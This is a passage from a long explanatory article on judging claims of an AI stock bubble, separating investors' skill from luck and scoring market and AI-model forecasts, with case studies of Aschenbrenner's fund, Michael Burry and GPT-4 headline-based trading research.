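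Lamont's *Waiting for the IPO wave* treats the absence of new listings as evidence that there was no bubble yet, so a wave of them would be evidence of one. By June, with SpaceX about to go public, Lamont was warning of a "season of chaos" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic went public in November and raised $81 billion. That is only about 8% of the buybacks Lamont had cited, so the test is whether American companies issue more shares than they buy back over a full year. Sales by early investors in the newly listed companies would be another warning sign.

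Supporters of the bubble view have been less specific. Econjared's newsletter says that nobody can time a collapse. That is probably true, but any price is compatible with a bubble that may burst at any time. The newsletter's claim about profits is easier to test. If the big cloud companies' cash flow grows enough to cover their spending without relying on gains on their stakes in AI developers, the central argument for a bubble fails, even if share prices have fallen in the meantime.

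Neither a crash nor its absence would settle whether AI shares are in a bubble. Nvidia lost nearly half its value after its October peak, but Greenwood and colleagues' threshold applies to whole industries, and single shares fall that far much more often. Even an industry-wide fall of 40% could follow from a reasonable bet that failed. Suppose such a fall within two years has an 80% chance if AI shares are in a bubble and a 30% chance if they are not. An investor who starts at even odds should put the chance of a bubble at 73% after a crash and 22% if two years pass without one.

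## Why success stories about AI investing prove little

AI shares climbed for years, and then Nvidia lost nearly half its value in six weeks. By late 2026, both optimists and pessimists could point to a bet that had paid off. Such a bet often becomes a success story, in which an investor or commentator was right about AI shares and therefore must have seen the move coming. But good results can also come from luck, or from exposure, which means that the investor held a lot of whatever went up:

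return above the safe rate = skill + β × (AI shares' return above the safe rate) + luck

Here β measures the portfolio's sensitivity to AI shares as a group rather than to the whole market. Suppose AI shares beat the safe rate by 60 percentage points in a year, and a fund with a β of 1.5 beats it by 100. Exposure accounts for 90 points, which leaves 10 for skill and luck together. If luck typically moves such a fund by 20 points a year in either direction, the 10 points are almost no evidence of skill.

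The fund's manager may have shown skill in choosing AI shares, but that was one decision, and people who decide by tossing a coin get one decision right half the time.

### How many perfect records chance produces

Suppose 1,000 people without any skill each make ten calls that have an even chance of being right. One person's chance of getting all ten right is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is

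1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 62%

Journalists will want to interview that person and will ignore the other 999. This is a selection effect, the distortion caused by remembering or reporting only the successes.

A perfect record is still some evidence of skill. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time has a 0.6% chance of getting ten out of ten, about six times the chance of someone tossing a coin. If one forecaster in ten is that good and the rest are guessing, about 41% of those with perfect records are skilled. That share falls to about 6% if only one in a hundred is that good.

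Real calls on AI shares also overlap, which makes impressive records much more common. A commentator who predicted every month for ten months that AI shares would be higher by the end of the year made something close to a single call. If 1,000 people had each repeated one call like this, with even odds of being right, about 500 would now have a perfect record. Because of hindsight bias, some of them would also sincerely remember being more certain than they were.

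### The luckiest of 545 strategies

Investors compare track records with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. A fund that beats the safe rate by an average of 20 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20 points, has a ratio of 1. Borrowing to double every bet doubles both the excess return and the standard deviation, so the ratio stays the same (apart from the cost of the loan). This makes the Sharpe ratio much harder to inflate than the return.

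The ratio is still an estimate from a limited record. For T periods, its standard error is roughly

s = √((1 + SR²/2) / (T − 1))

where SR is the ratio per period. For a record in daily returns, this works out to about one divided by the square root of the number of years. After four years, a strategy with no skill will typically show a yearly Sharpe ratio somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

The best of many such strategies will look much better than that. If N independent strategies have no skill, the highest ratio among them should be about

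SR₀ = s × [0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))]

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For N = 545, the two z values are 2.91 and 3.21, so the winner should look about 3.1 standard errors better than zero. Over four years, that is a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.5, which most investors would consider excellent. The bar rises slowly with the number of strategies, from 2.5 standard errors for 100 to 3.3 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

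In 2014, David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado built this bar into the deflated Sharpe ratio:

DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1) × SR²/4))

Φ converts the result into a probability. A value near 1 means the record beats the best result expected from N strategies without skill by more than chance can easily explain. γ₃ is the skewness of the returns, which is negative for a strategy with many small gains and rare large losses. γ₄ is their kurtosis, which is high when extreme days are common. For a profitable strategy, negative skewness and high kurtosis both widen the margin of error.

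The figure of 545 comes from Dehkordi and colleagues, who logged every model, filter and strategy they had tried before testing whether AI models could trade on news. Their test ran for 139 days, so the bar was a Sharpe ratio of about 0.26 a day, or 4.2 a year. The highest Sharpe ratio among their main strategies was 1.88 before trading costs, and the best deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.024.

They later searched for conditions under which the signal worked better, and found versions with yearly Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 in one quarter of 2025. All of these versions lost money after costs on 2026 data. By the formula, the best of all 1,620 trials they had logged by then should reach about 7 over a 59-day quarter without any skill. Counting only the 75 combinations of model and condition in that search lowers this figure to about 5, so whether 6.8 looks like skill depends on how honestly a researcher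 counts the trials. Few investors keep such a log, and nobody keeps one for all the investors from whom journalists choose their success stories.

### Many shares, one bet

A fund with 20 AI holdings that all went up seems to have been right 20 times. If every pair of holdings has the same correlation ρ, n holdings carry only as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

separate bets. With a correlation of 0.6, 20 holdings count as 1.6 bets, and adding hundreds more would never raise the number above 1.7. AI shares have good reasons to move together. SK Hynix sells memory to Nvidia, Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, CoreWeave rents computing power to OpenAI, and power companies supply the data centers. An investor who owned all of them made money when the spending grew, and stood to lose on all of them at once if it stopped.

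Even in a portfolio of unrelated shares, a few produce most of the gain. Hendrik Bessembinder's 2018 study of about 26,000 American shares from 1926 to 2016 found that only 43% beat one-month Treasury bills over their time on the market. The best 4% of companies accounted for all of the market's gain over those bills, and the rest together only matched them.

Compounding helps produce this pattern. Suppose a share rises 60% or falls 40% each year with equal odds, an average gain of 10% a year. After ten years the average share is worth 2.6 times its starting price, but the typical one has lost 18%, and only 17% of shares beat the average. One in 1,024 ends at 110 times its starting price. An investor with no skill who holds a few shares will therefore usually trail the market but occasionally beat it by a huge margin, so luck alone can be expected to produce some fortunes from single shares.

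Owning one of the great winners at some point isn't rare. An investor who picks ten shares at random has a 34% chance of including at least one company from the best 4%, but keeping it is harder. SoftBank built a stake of nearly 5% in Nvidia in 2017 and had sold it by early 2019. That stake would have been worth more than $200 billion when Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025. Nvidia's shares also lost about two-thirds of their value between late 2021 and late 2022, which gave other early buyers a reason to sell. The people now known for buying Nvidia early are mostly those who kept their shares, and someone who did so only because they never checked their account would have done as well as a skilled investor.

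### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner has a better claim to foresight than most because he published his forecast in advance. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher released a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he described AI as an industrial process that would need giant new computing clusters, power plants and chip factories. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) quotes a New Yorker article that credits the essay with several predictions that came true, including that AI infrastructure spending would rival the US defense budget by 2027 and that software companies would struggle.

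Aschenbrenner then started a hedge fund of the same name with about $225 million, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). The fund invested in data center operators, memory makers and power suppliers, and bet against software companies. Prajan lists returns of 67%, 33% and 56% in the last three quarters of 2025, followed by 439% in the first half of 2026.

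Praise for Aschenbrenner grew with his returns. Fortune (2025) reported in October that opinion was still split between people who considered him a rare genius and others, including former colleagues, who saw him as a lucky novice. By the following summer, according to The Free Press, the podcaster Tim Ferriss was calling him "as close to clairvoyant as you could possibly be."

In the second half of July 2026, most of the fund's favorite AI shares fell by more than 30%, while the software shares it had bet against rose by a similar amount. The bets against software added to the fund's losses rather than protecting it, because they and the AI holdings both depended on investors continuing to believe that AI was about to take over the economy.

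Borrowing made the fall far worse. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, cites a report that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. With three dollars borrowed for each of its own, a 25% fall in the value of the investments wipes out the fund's capital. The fund lost 67% that month but survived and kept a large stake in Anthropic, so the borrowing can't have applied to all of its money. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and it sold most of its public portfolio to the investment firm Citadel at more than 10% below market value. Lutz (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, puts the loss at $30 billion, and Prajan puts it at $35 billion.

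The hedge fund manager Cliff Asness joked to The Free Press that "you never go full Kelly." The Kelly criterion is a formula for the fraction of capital to invest so that it grows fastest in the long run. For shares, that fraction is roughly the expected yearly return above the safe rate divided by the variance. If AI shares have a yearly standard deviation of 50%, the variance is 0.25. Under the formula, an investor who expects them to beat the safe rate by 20 points a year would put 80% of the fund into them. Holding three dollars of shares for each dollar of capital would fit the formula only if the investor expected them to beat the safe rate by 75 points a year.

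Early investors still did extremely well. A dollar in the fund at the start of April 2025 grew to about $18.70 by the end of June 2026 and was worth about $6.50 at the end of September. Someone who joined at the start of July 2026, when the record looked best, had 35 cents of each dollar left by then.

The fund's returns are weak evidence of skill. If the gains of early 2026 were spread evenly over two quarters, its Sharpe ratio up to June was about 2.2 standard errors above zero, less than the 2.5 expected from the luckiest of 100 funds with no skill. Including the third quarter of 2026 lowers the figure to about 1.5. The estimate is rough because it rests on six quarterly returns, and it overstates the evidence of skill because it compares the fund with zero rather than with other AI shares.

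Stanciuc concludes that the thesis may well have been right and that poor risk management undid the fund. That is plausible, but investors can explain away nearly any loss as the right idea at the wrong size. The essay's record on AI spending is evidence that Aschenbrenner understood where the technology was going, but it is much weaker evidence about whether share prices had already allowed for it. An AI governance expert told Fortune (2025) that the ideas were not new. If many people in the industry held the same view in 2024, the public heard mainly about the one whose fund rose more than tenfold.

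Aschenbrenner told investors on November 24 that the fund was up 88.5% for the year to September and had lost 65% in the third quarter, Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. Both numbers are correct, but a success story could mention only the gain for the year.

### Michael Burry's bets against AI shares

Michael Burry became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, and many investors treat his bets as forecasts. He mostly uses put options, which give the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. A put gains value when the share falls, and the buyer can lose no more than what they paid for it.

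On November 3, 2025, Burry's firm, Scion, disclosed puts on Nvidia and the software company Palantir. Reporters described a $1.1 billion bet, but that was the value of the shares the options covered, and Sherwood News (2025) later corrected its article on this point. According to Parameter, Burry put the actual cost at around $10 million for each position, so the two together cost about 2% of the reported amount.

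These quarterly filings also leave out the options' strike prices and expiry dates, and they show holdings on a single day. An article on Webull cites a filing that listed puts on Nvidia and Chinese companies as evidence that Burry timed the tariff sell-off of April 2025 "perfectly", but acknowledges that the filing shows only what Scion held on March 31. Nvidia's fall that April had reversed by June, so the result depended on when Burry sold.

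Scion stopped filing after Burry deregistered it in mid-November 2025, Quartz reported. Since then the public record has been mainly his own posts in a $39-a-month newsletter. Fortune's *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent* (2025) reports that he compared Nvidia with Cisco, the networking firm that led the dot-com boom and then collapsed. On April 10, 2026, he disclosed new Nvidia puts with a strike price of $115, according to Suresh's *‘The Big Short’ Burry Adds Nvidia Puts, Buys GameStop, JD.com, Alibaba* (2026).

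By September 10 he had sold another set of Nvidia puts, which expired in December. According to IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Sells Nvidia Puts Days After Opening a Long Position* (2026), he sold them because of time decay, the value a put loses each day the share doesn't fall. Nvidia peaked less than four weeks later, so he sold the puts shortly before the fall they were meant to profit from.

Burry still had other bets and profited from the crash. On November 13, the day after Jensen Huang resigned, he told Nvidia's shareholders to "get out", as Ishtiaque (2026) reported in *Michael Burry Says 'Get Out' of Nvidia Stock*. The shares fell 14% in a single day a week later, so the call was good over that period. On November 16, Stenlund (2026) reported in *Burry* that Burry would not buy Nvidia however far it fell. The German article *Kasse gemacht* (2026) then reported that he sold most of his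 Nvidia shorts at a profit.

Ten days after Stenlund's report, Burry held call options on Nvidia, which gain when the share price rises, and they had doubled in value. According to 金融界's *大空头”突然转向！清仓纳指看跌期权、当前几乎全面做多 英伟达交易计划曝光* (2026), he described himself as almost entirely long for the time being and planned to bet against Nvidia again near $200. Changing position quickly can be good trading, but it also means that admirers will be able to point to a recent position of his that was right, whichever way Nvidia's share price moves next.

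Judging his record would require knowing every option he bought and what each one cost. Suppose an investor spends $10 million a year on puts for ten years. The puts expire worthless in nine of those years and pay $80 million in the other, when the market crashes. Journalists will report a $70 million profit that year, but the investor has lost $20 million over the decade.

### What record would show skill

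Skilled investors may still exist, so dismissing every good record as luck is also a mistake. The same arithmetic gives the amount of evidence needed to indicate skill. The table assumes returns measured against a benchmark and calls with even odds.

| The investor's edge | Needed to stand 2 standard errors above chance | Needed to match the luckiest of 1,000 without skill |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5 | 16 years | 42 years |
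| Yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 | 4 years | 11 years |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio of 2 | 1 year | just under 3 years |
| 55% of calls right | 400 calls | 1,060 calls |
| 60% of calls right | 100 calls | 265 calls |

Only independent bets count as separate evidence of skill, so a trader who makes many of them can show skill much sooner than someone with one grand theory. The yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly the edge per bet multiplied by the square root of the number of independent bets a year. With an edge of 0.1 standard deviations per bet, 100 bets a year give a ratio of 1 and four bets give 0.2. At 0.2, an investor would need 100 years of returns to get two standard errors above chance. Someone who bets only on AI becoming enormous makes perhaps one or two independent bets a decade, and could be extremely skilled without ever being able to prove it from returns.

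The benchmark should have the same exposure as the investor. For a fund like Aschenbrenner's, that means a basket of chip, data center and power shares, chosen in advance and held with the same amount of borrowed money. For a commentator who always expects Nvidia to rise, the benchmark is the rule "Nvidia will rise", which was right in most recent years and takes no skill to follow.

The right-hand column applies to people who became known because they had done well. The middle column applies when someone chooses the investor first and scores only later results. If scoring starts with Aschenbrenner's November 2026 letter, a Sharpe ratio of 1 against an AI benchmark would not be distinguishable from luck until late 2030, two years after the date he gives for superintelligence.

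## How well people and markets have forecast AI-linked prices

Separating an investor's skill from luck takes years of returns, but banks and research firms publish numerical forecasts for specific dates, which anyone can check against the outcome. Every December, strategists forecast where the S&P 500 will stand a year later. Analysts who follow Nvidia publish target prices for its shares, usually for twelve months ahead.

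### Three scores and their benchmarks

A forecaster's score means little until we compare it with the score of a simple rule that anyone could have followed. For forecasts of direction, the score is the hit rate, or the share of calls that were right. The American market has risen in roughly three years out of four, so someone who said "up" every year would have been right about 75% of the time. A forecaster who called the yearly direction correctly 60% of the time would beat a coin toss but do worse than that simple rule.

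For size, the usual score is the mean absolute error:

MAE = (|F₁ − A₁| + … + |Fₙ − Aₙ|) / n

Suppose a strategist forecasts gains of 5% and 10% in two years, and the market gains 20% and 14%. The errors are 15 and 4 points, which average 9.5. That is better than forecasting no change every year, which has an average error of 17 points, but worse than forecasting an 8% gain every year, which has an average error of 9.

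For probabilities, the Brier score averages the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a crash happens in one year out of ten. Someone who gave it a 10% chance every year scores 0.09, and someone who was certain of a crash every year scores 0.9, despite having predicted the crash. A forecaster who said 5% in the nine calm years and 40% in the crash year scores 0.04, which shows skill.

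### Year-end targets for the S&P 500

Bloomberg surveys Wall Street strategists and publishes the average of their targets. The table uses the averages reported by Fortune (2022), Fortune (2023), Advisor Perspectives (2025) and an Investing.com article, *S&P 500* (2025). It measures gains from the index's approximate level at the time of each survey.

| Target for the end of | Index at the time | Average target | Expected gain | Actual gain |
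|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,811 | 4,078 | 7% | 25% |
| 2024 | 4,560 | 4,664 | 2% | 29% |
| 2025 | 6,068 | 6,614 | 9% | 13% |
| 2026 | 6,931 | 7,555 | 9% | 5% (to December 4) |

From 2023 to 2025, the average S&P 500 target missed by about 16 percentage points a year. A forecast of no change every year would have missed by 22 points, and a forecast of an 8% gain every year by 14. Even the most optimistic forecasters underestimated the AI rally. The highest initial target for 2024 was 5,200, and the index passed it in less than three months, according to Fortune's *S&P 500’s 2024 rally shocked forecasters expecting it to fizzle* (2024).

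The strategists got the direction right in all three years, but so would anyone who always predicted a rise. According to Chachra's *The Forecasters Were Right*, their average forecast for 2022 was a gain of 8%, and the market fell 19%. Forecasts that stay near an ordinary year's gain will be too low in booms and far too high in crashes. Hackett (2024) found that the strategists' forecasts were too low in 13 of 16 years. In 2008, they were 64.3% too high, according to Bailey, Borwein and colleagues.

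Older forecasts were no better. LeCompte, in *The Annual Business Week Stock Market Forecasts*, scored the magazine's yearly panel of experts from 1997 to 2008. Their average forecast missed by 18.4%, compared with 14.8% for a rule that extended the market's average growth since 1951, though twelve years is a very small sample.

Strategists also revise their targets to follow the market. Schwab Asset Management's *Time of the Season … For Year-End Targets* reports that the median 2025 target for the S&P 500 was 6,570 in January, 6,001 after the tariff sell-off in April, and 6,538 by October. Avantis Investors' *2025 Market Forecasters' Report Card* (2025) found that at least 15 of 20 firms cut their targets that April, and more than half of the new targets implied a loss for the year. The index ended the year up 16%, so the original targets were much more accurate than the April revisions.

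The average target for 2026, 7,555, looks accurate so far. The index closed at 7,297 on December 4 (Yardeni, 2026, *US MARKET CALL*), 3.4% below the target. But the target was 3.4% too low at the market's peak on October 6 and 9% too high on November 20, so its accuracy depends heavily on the index's level on a single day in December.

The strategists were also close partly by luck, because two large errors, about profits and about valuations, mostly cancelled out. Bloomberg columnist Jonathan Levin wrote in December 2025, in an article carried by Advisor Perspectives, that profits only had to keep growing at about 12% for shares to deliver a double-digit return. *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market* (Ro, 2026) reports that profits grew by about 34% in 2026 while the index rose only about 7%. Investors therefore paid about a fifth less for each dollar of profit. Forecasters had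 also expected the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates, but it never did, according to *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026).

*Major brokerages see S&P 500 index extending gains in 2027* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) puts brokerages' average target for the S&P 500 at the end of 2027 at 8,591, about 17% above the index's level at the time. Klement on Investing puts the typical error of strategists' forecasts over 20 years at 19%. Allowing two such errors either way gives a range from a 21% fall to a 55% rise, which is about the range someone with no opinion on the market would give.

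### Price targets for Nvidia

Analysts who follow single companies know them much better than strategists do, and their targets can be combined into a forecast for the whole index. Over 20 years, FactSet found, these combined targets were 7.2% too high on average, and Klement on Investing gives their typical error as 17%, hardly better than the strategists' 19%. The combined targets did unusually well in 2023. By early December, the index's companies were only 1.7% away from the combined target, while strategists were 15 points too low, according to BNN Bloomberg's *November’s Stock Rally Embarrassed Strategists But Vindicated Analysts* (2023).

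Forecasts of Nvidia's share price have been worse. In October 2024, the shares cost $143.59 and 38 analysts had an average target of $145.84, according to Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Stock Forecast* (2024). They rated the stock a "Strong Buy", which is odd for an expected gain of less than 2%. The price had probably risen faster than they had updated their targets. A year later, the shares cost about $180, a gain of 25%.

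Around the turn of 2026, the average analyst target for Nvidia was $256, about 34% above the share price, according to Webull's *Nvidia Stock Had a Volatile 2025*. The shares closed at $154.57 at the start of December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Ends at $154.57 With Volume at 0.21 Times Five-Day Average* (2026). That was 19% below their price when the analysts set the target and 40% below the target itself. Analysts had forecast a much larger gain before this bad year than before the good year, when they expected almost none.

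The newest targets can't be judged until late 2027, but they have started badly. On November 7, 2026, the average target for Nvidia was $318.85, and 53 of the 54 firms covering the stock rated it a buy and one a hold, according to Rich (2026), in *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Has Average Price Target of $318.85*. Jensen Huang resigned five days later, and the share price would now have to double to reach that average. Analysts could not have been expected to foresee an undisclosed affair, but AI shares had been falling for a month by then, and no firm recommended selling. Ratings carry very little information when nearly all firms give the same one and it is nearly always "buy".

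### Shuffled cards and 6,582 forecasts

Researchers have scored market forecasters for almost a century. *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, published by the economist Alfred Cowles in 1933, tested the predictions of 24 financial publications. Cowles calculated what an investor would have earned by following each one and, for comparison, by following random advice drawn from a shuffled deck of numbered cards. The publications' advice earned four percentage points a year less than the random advice, according to Blockworks' *The new math of new news*, and the best of them only matched it.

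The largest modern count comes from the research firm CXO Advisory. From 2005 to 2012, it collected 6,582 public forecasts of the American stock market by 68 experts, some from archives going back to 1998. CXO Advisory's *Guru Grades* (2026) reports that 46.9% were right. CXO subtracts normal growth before grading, so a bullish six-month forecast counts as right only if the index gains about 4%. The 46.9% should therefore be compared with roughly half, not with the three years in four in which the market goes up.

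The forecasts were not independent, because many experts repeated their opinion from the week before, which CXO itself lists as a weakness. If they had been independent, a shortfall of three points over so many forecasts would be much too large to be chance. CXO also had to judge what vague statements meant. It is safer to conclude that the experts as a group had no skill at timing the market than that an investor could profit by doing the opposite of what they said.

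CXO has started again with forecasts made since 2022. By December 2, 2026, it had counted 1,222, and 42% were right. Someone who had said "stocks will go higher" on the same dates would have been right 62% of the time under the same rules. Of the 21 graded experts, only Ed Yardeni, who runs a research firm, did better, with 36 of 51 calls right, or 71%. But with 51 calls, chance typically moves a hit rate by about 7 points, and the luckiest of 21 people without skill should beat the benchmark by nearly twice that, well above Yardeni's lead of 9 points.

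A good record in the first period was a poor guide to accuracy in the second. Six of the eight people who appear in both records did worse the second time. Louis Navellier's accuracy fell from 60% to 46%, and Bob Doll's fell from 55% to 41%.

### Scoring the crash calls

Most warnings about an AI bubble have no date, so they can't be proven wrong. Mouynes calls "AI is a risk" a theme, not a forecast. She graded 135 yearly outlooks from 15 institutions and found that only 16% named the event that later moved markets.

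In December 2025, Peter Berezin of BCA Research predicted that an "AI reality check" would drag the S&P 500 down about 24%, to 5,280, by the end of 2026 and tip the United States into a recession. On December 4, 2026, the index was up 5%, so his forecast was off by 29 percentage points, compared with 4 for the average strategist. He had also been the most bearish strategist in 2025, when he wrongly expected a recession.

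Berezin's forecast was partly right, since Nvidia lost nearly half its value in six weeks, and he deserves some credit for predicting where the trouble would start. But the rest of the market and the economy held up far better than he predicted, and investors who sold everything on his advice missed the gain.

CXO's record includes the most persistent pessimists, the fund managers Jeremy Grantham and John Hussman. Since 2022, 19% of Grantham's calls and 17% of Hussman's have been right, and almost none were bullish. Bearish calls by all forecasters in CXO's data were right 23% of the time, so the two managers' low scores mainly reflect their constant pessimism in a rising market. If AI shares crash in 2027, both will seem to have foreseen it, but their scores should still include every earlier call.

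In December 2025, a model from Bayes Business School in London forecast that the S&P 500 would return about 6% more than the risk-free rate over the next year. Mousavi, in *Slimmed down AI models are best at forecasting market trends*, concluded that if there was an AI bubble, it would not burst in that time. From the end of 2025 to December 4, 2026, the index returned nearly 8% including dividends, about 4 points more than the risk-free rate. The forecast was about 2 points too high, which is very close for a stock market forecast.

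This was an easy test, though, because American shares have beaten the safe rate by 6 to 8 points a year on average over the long run, and anyone who forecast that average would have scored about as well. Mousavi reports that the model reduces errors by about 30% compared with the historical average, and that it has correctly called the direction of every rolling one-year period since 2020. Those periods overlap, so they amount to about six separate years, only one of which was bad. The claim about the bubble is harder to score because Mousavi didn't define a burst. The S&P 500 did not crash, but the fall in Nvidia's shares might count as a burst.

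### Probabilities from options, betting markets and panels

A target price hides how unsure the forecaster is. Option prices don't, because an option on a share is worth more when large moves are likely. If the share's yearly moves roughly follow a bell curve (in logarithms), the chance that the price ends the year below a level K is

P(below K) = Φ([ln(K/S) − (r − σ²/2)] / σ)

S is today's price, r is the safe interest rate, σ is the yearly volatility that option prices imply, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Around the turn of 2026, Nvidia cost about $190 and its options implied a volatility of roughly 40%. With a safe rate of 3.6%, the formula gives a 20% chance of reaching the analysts' average target of $256 and a 34% chance of ending below $155, about where the shares stood in early December. Option prices therefore implied that a fall of that size would be fairly ordinary,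 though they did not predict it.

These probabilities overstate how much shares will move, because investors pay extra for protection against falls. The VIX has averaged about four points above the market's actual volatility since 1990. Option prices are still a much better starting point for a realistic range than the gap between the highest and lowest strategist forecasts. For 2026, those forecasts ran from 7,000 to 8,100, which Levin noted was the narrowest range since at least 2018. The index was outside that range at its November low.

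Panels of experts tend to be overconfident. Over a decade, the economists Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked American chief financial officers for a range they were 80% confident would contain the S&P 500's return over the next year. The actual return fell within that range only 36% of the time.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, do better in this respect. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found in 2013 that prices in these markets were well calibrated shortly before the outcome, meaning that events priced at 70 cents happened about 70% of the time. For events further away, traders overpriced unlikely events and underpriced likely ones. So a 10-cent price on a contract for an AI crash within two years probably overstates the chance somewhat.

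Prediction markets add little information about AI companies' values where options already exist. A contract on whether Nvidia will close above $200 should cost about what Nvidia's options imply, or traders could profit from the difference. The markets are more useful for questions that options don't cover, such as when a private company will go public or which company will be the world's most valuable. But few such questions have been settled, and it takes about 84 independent events to distinguish a forecaster whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% predictions come true 60% of the time. Ten contracts on Nvidia's price on the same day count as roughly one event.

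### What is easier to forecast than direction

Volatility is the clearest case. Large moves tend to follow large moves, so the recent past contains real information. A simple and widely used rule updates the expected size of tomorrow's move like this:

σ²(tomorrow) = 0.94 × σ²(today) + 0.06 × (today's return)²

If the S&P 500 typically moves 1% a day and then falls 3.7%, as it did on November 20, the expected size of the next move rises to 1.3%. The rule doesn't predict its direction. Torben Andersen and Tim Bollerslev found in 1998 that standard models could account for about half of the variation in daily volatility. The comparable figure for the direction of returns is usually below 1%.

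Company revenue is also fairly predictable a short time ahead. Webull gives analysts' estimate of Nvidia's sales in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 as $213.2 billion. Three of the four quarters were already known, so analysts were forecasting only the last one, at about $65 billion. Nvidia reported $68 billion for that quarter, so the forecast was about 4% too low.

Forecasters correctly predicted that AI spending would grow but greatly underestimated how much. Goldman Sachs calculated in late 2025 that analysts had begun both 2024 and 2025 expecting the large cloud companies to raise capital spending by about 20%. It grew by more than 50% in each year. The consensus forecast for 2026 was $527 billion for five companies, but by February the plans of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone came to about $505 billion. Companies also underestimated their own spending. Alphabet planned to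 spend $75 billion in 2025 and spent $91 billion, while Meta planned $60 billion to $65 billion and spent $72 billion.

Correctly forecasting that spending did not guarantee correctly forecasting prices. An investor who knew at the start of 2026 that Alphabet would roughly double its spending and that Nvidia's orders would reach a record might have bought Nvidia shares. That investor would have lost 19% by early December, although selling at the October peak would have made a profit. Jadeja (2026), in *52 Analysts See This Much Upside for Nvidia Stock. Here's My Take*, noted in mid-November that the shares had fallen 30% in a month while record orders were still arriving.

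To predict a company's share price from AI progress, a forecaster must also estimate how much revenue better models will bring in, how much of that revenue will become profit, and how much of the total profit will go to that company. In a survey by the group AI Digest at the start of 2025, participants came fairly close in predicting AI systems' year-end scores on several benchmarks, but their median forecast for the combined revenue of the leading AI developers was only about half the true figure. Even a forecaster who gets profits right must still judge how much profit investors already expected and what return they will demand.

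A rise in the discount rate can cancel most of the gain from higher profits. The $100 share in the earlier examples has a $4 dividend, 4% growth and an 8% discount rate. If an AI boom raises the dividend by 34%, to $5.36, and the discount rate rises by one point to 9%, the new price is 5.36/(0.09 − 0.04), or about $107. Something similar happened in 2026, when profits grew by about 34%, the ten-year bond yield rose by about a point and the S&P 500 gained about 7%. The match is partly a coincidence, since investors also doubted that the profits would last. But a forecaster who correctly predicted the profit growth and ignored interest rates would have expected a gain of 34%.

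## How well AI models forecast share prices

Human forecasters have mostly failed to beat simple rules, so researchers have turned to AI models, which can process far more company news than any analyst. Several studies report large profits from these models' forecasts, and others find none. The studies differ in which companies they cover, how long the shares are held, and how well they avoid testing models on events already covered in their training data.

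### From a headline to a trade

A language model produces text, so researchers first have to turn its answers into numbers. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2026), Lopez-Lira and Tang gave GPT-4 one headline at a time and asked whether it was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. They scored "YES" (good) as 1, "NO" (bad) as −1 and "UNKNOWN" as 0. Each day, they simulated buying the shares with positive scores and selling short those with negative ones.

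Judging how a headline will affect a share price takes more than detecting a positive tone. In December 2023, a headline reported that the insurer Cigna had dropped its pursuit of rival Humana and planned a big share buyback. A commercial sentiment program scored the headline as good news for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as bad news because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover premium.

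The usual measure of such scores is the information coefficient (IC), the correlation between forecasts and later returns. Researchers often calculate it from ranks. Each day they rank n shares by forecast and again by return, and compute

IC = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a share's two ranks. They then average the results over many days. If a model ranks five shares 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and they finish 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the squared differences add up to 4 and the IC is 0.8. A model that guesses at random has an average IC of zero.

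Real forecasts of share prices are far below 0.8. An IC of 0.05 means, roughly, that if we pick two shares at random, the one the model ranks higher will do better 51.7% of the time. Such a small edge can still be valuable if spread over many independent bets. An IC of 0.02 on 100 unrelated shares every trading day would give a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 3 before trading costs.

### Studies that found an edge

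Lopez-Lira and Tang tested GPT-4 on about 159,000 headlines about 4,123 American companies, from October 2021 to May 2024. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it should not have included the outcomes. For news released while the market was closed, their portfolio gained between the previous close and the next open on 93% of days. For news released during trading hours, the initial price reaction favored the portfolio on 89% of days.

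These rates count days, and each day's portfolio holds many shares, so they overstate how often the model is right about a single company. If a model made predictions about 50 unrelated shares a day and was right about each one 60% of the time, it would be right about most of them on 90% of days. Lopez-Lira and Tang point out that nobody could have earned these gains without buying before the news came out.

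Prices then kept drifting in the direction of GPT-4's score, and an ordinary investor could trade only on this later drift. A portfolio that bought at the open and sold at the close earned an average of 0.34% a day, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 before costs. About three-quarters of the return came from betting against companies with bad news. Because the portfolio replaced nearly all its holdings every day, trading costs of 0.10% for each purchase and sale together cut the ratio to 1.29, and costs of 0.20% eliminated the profit.

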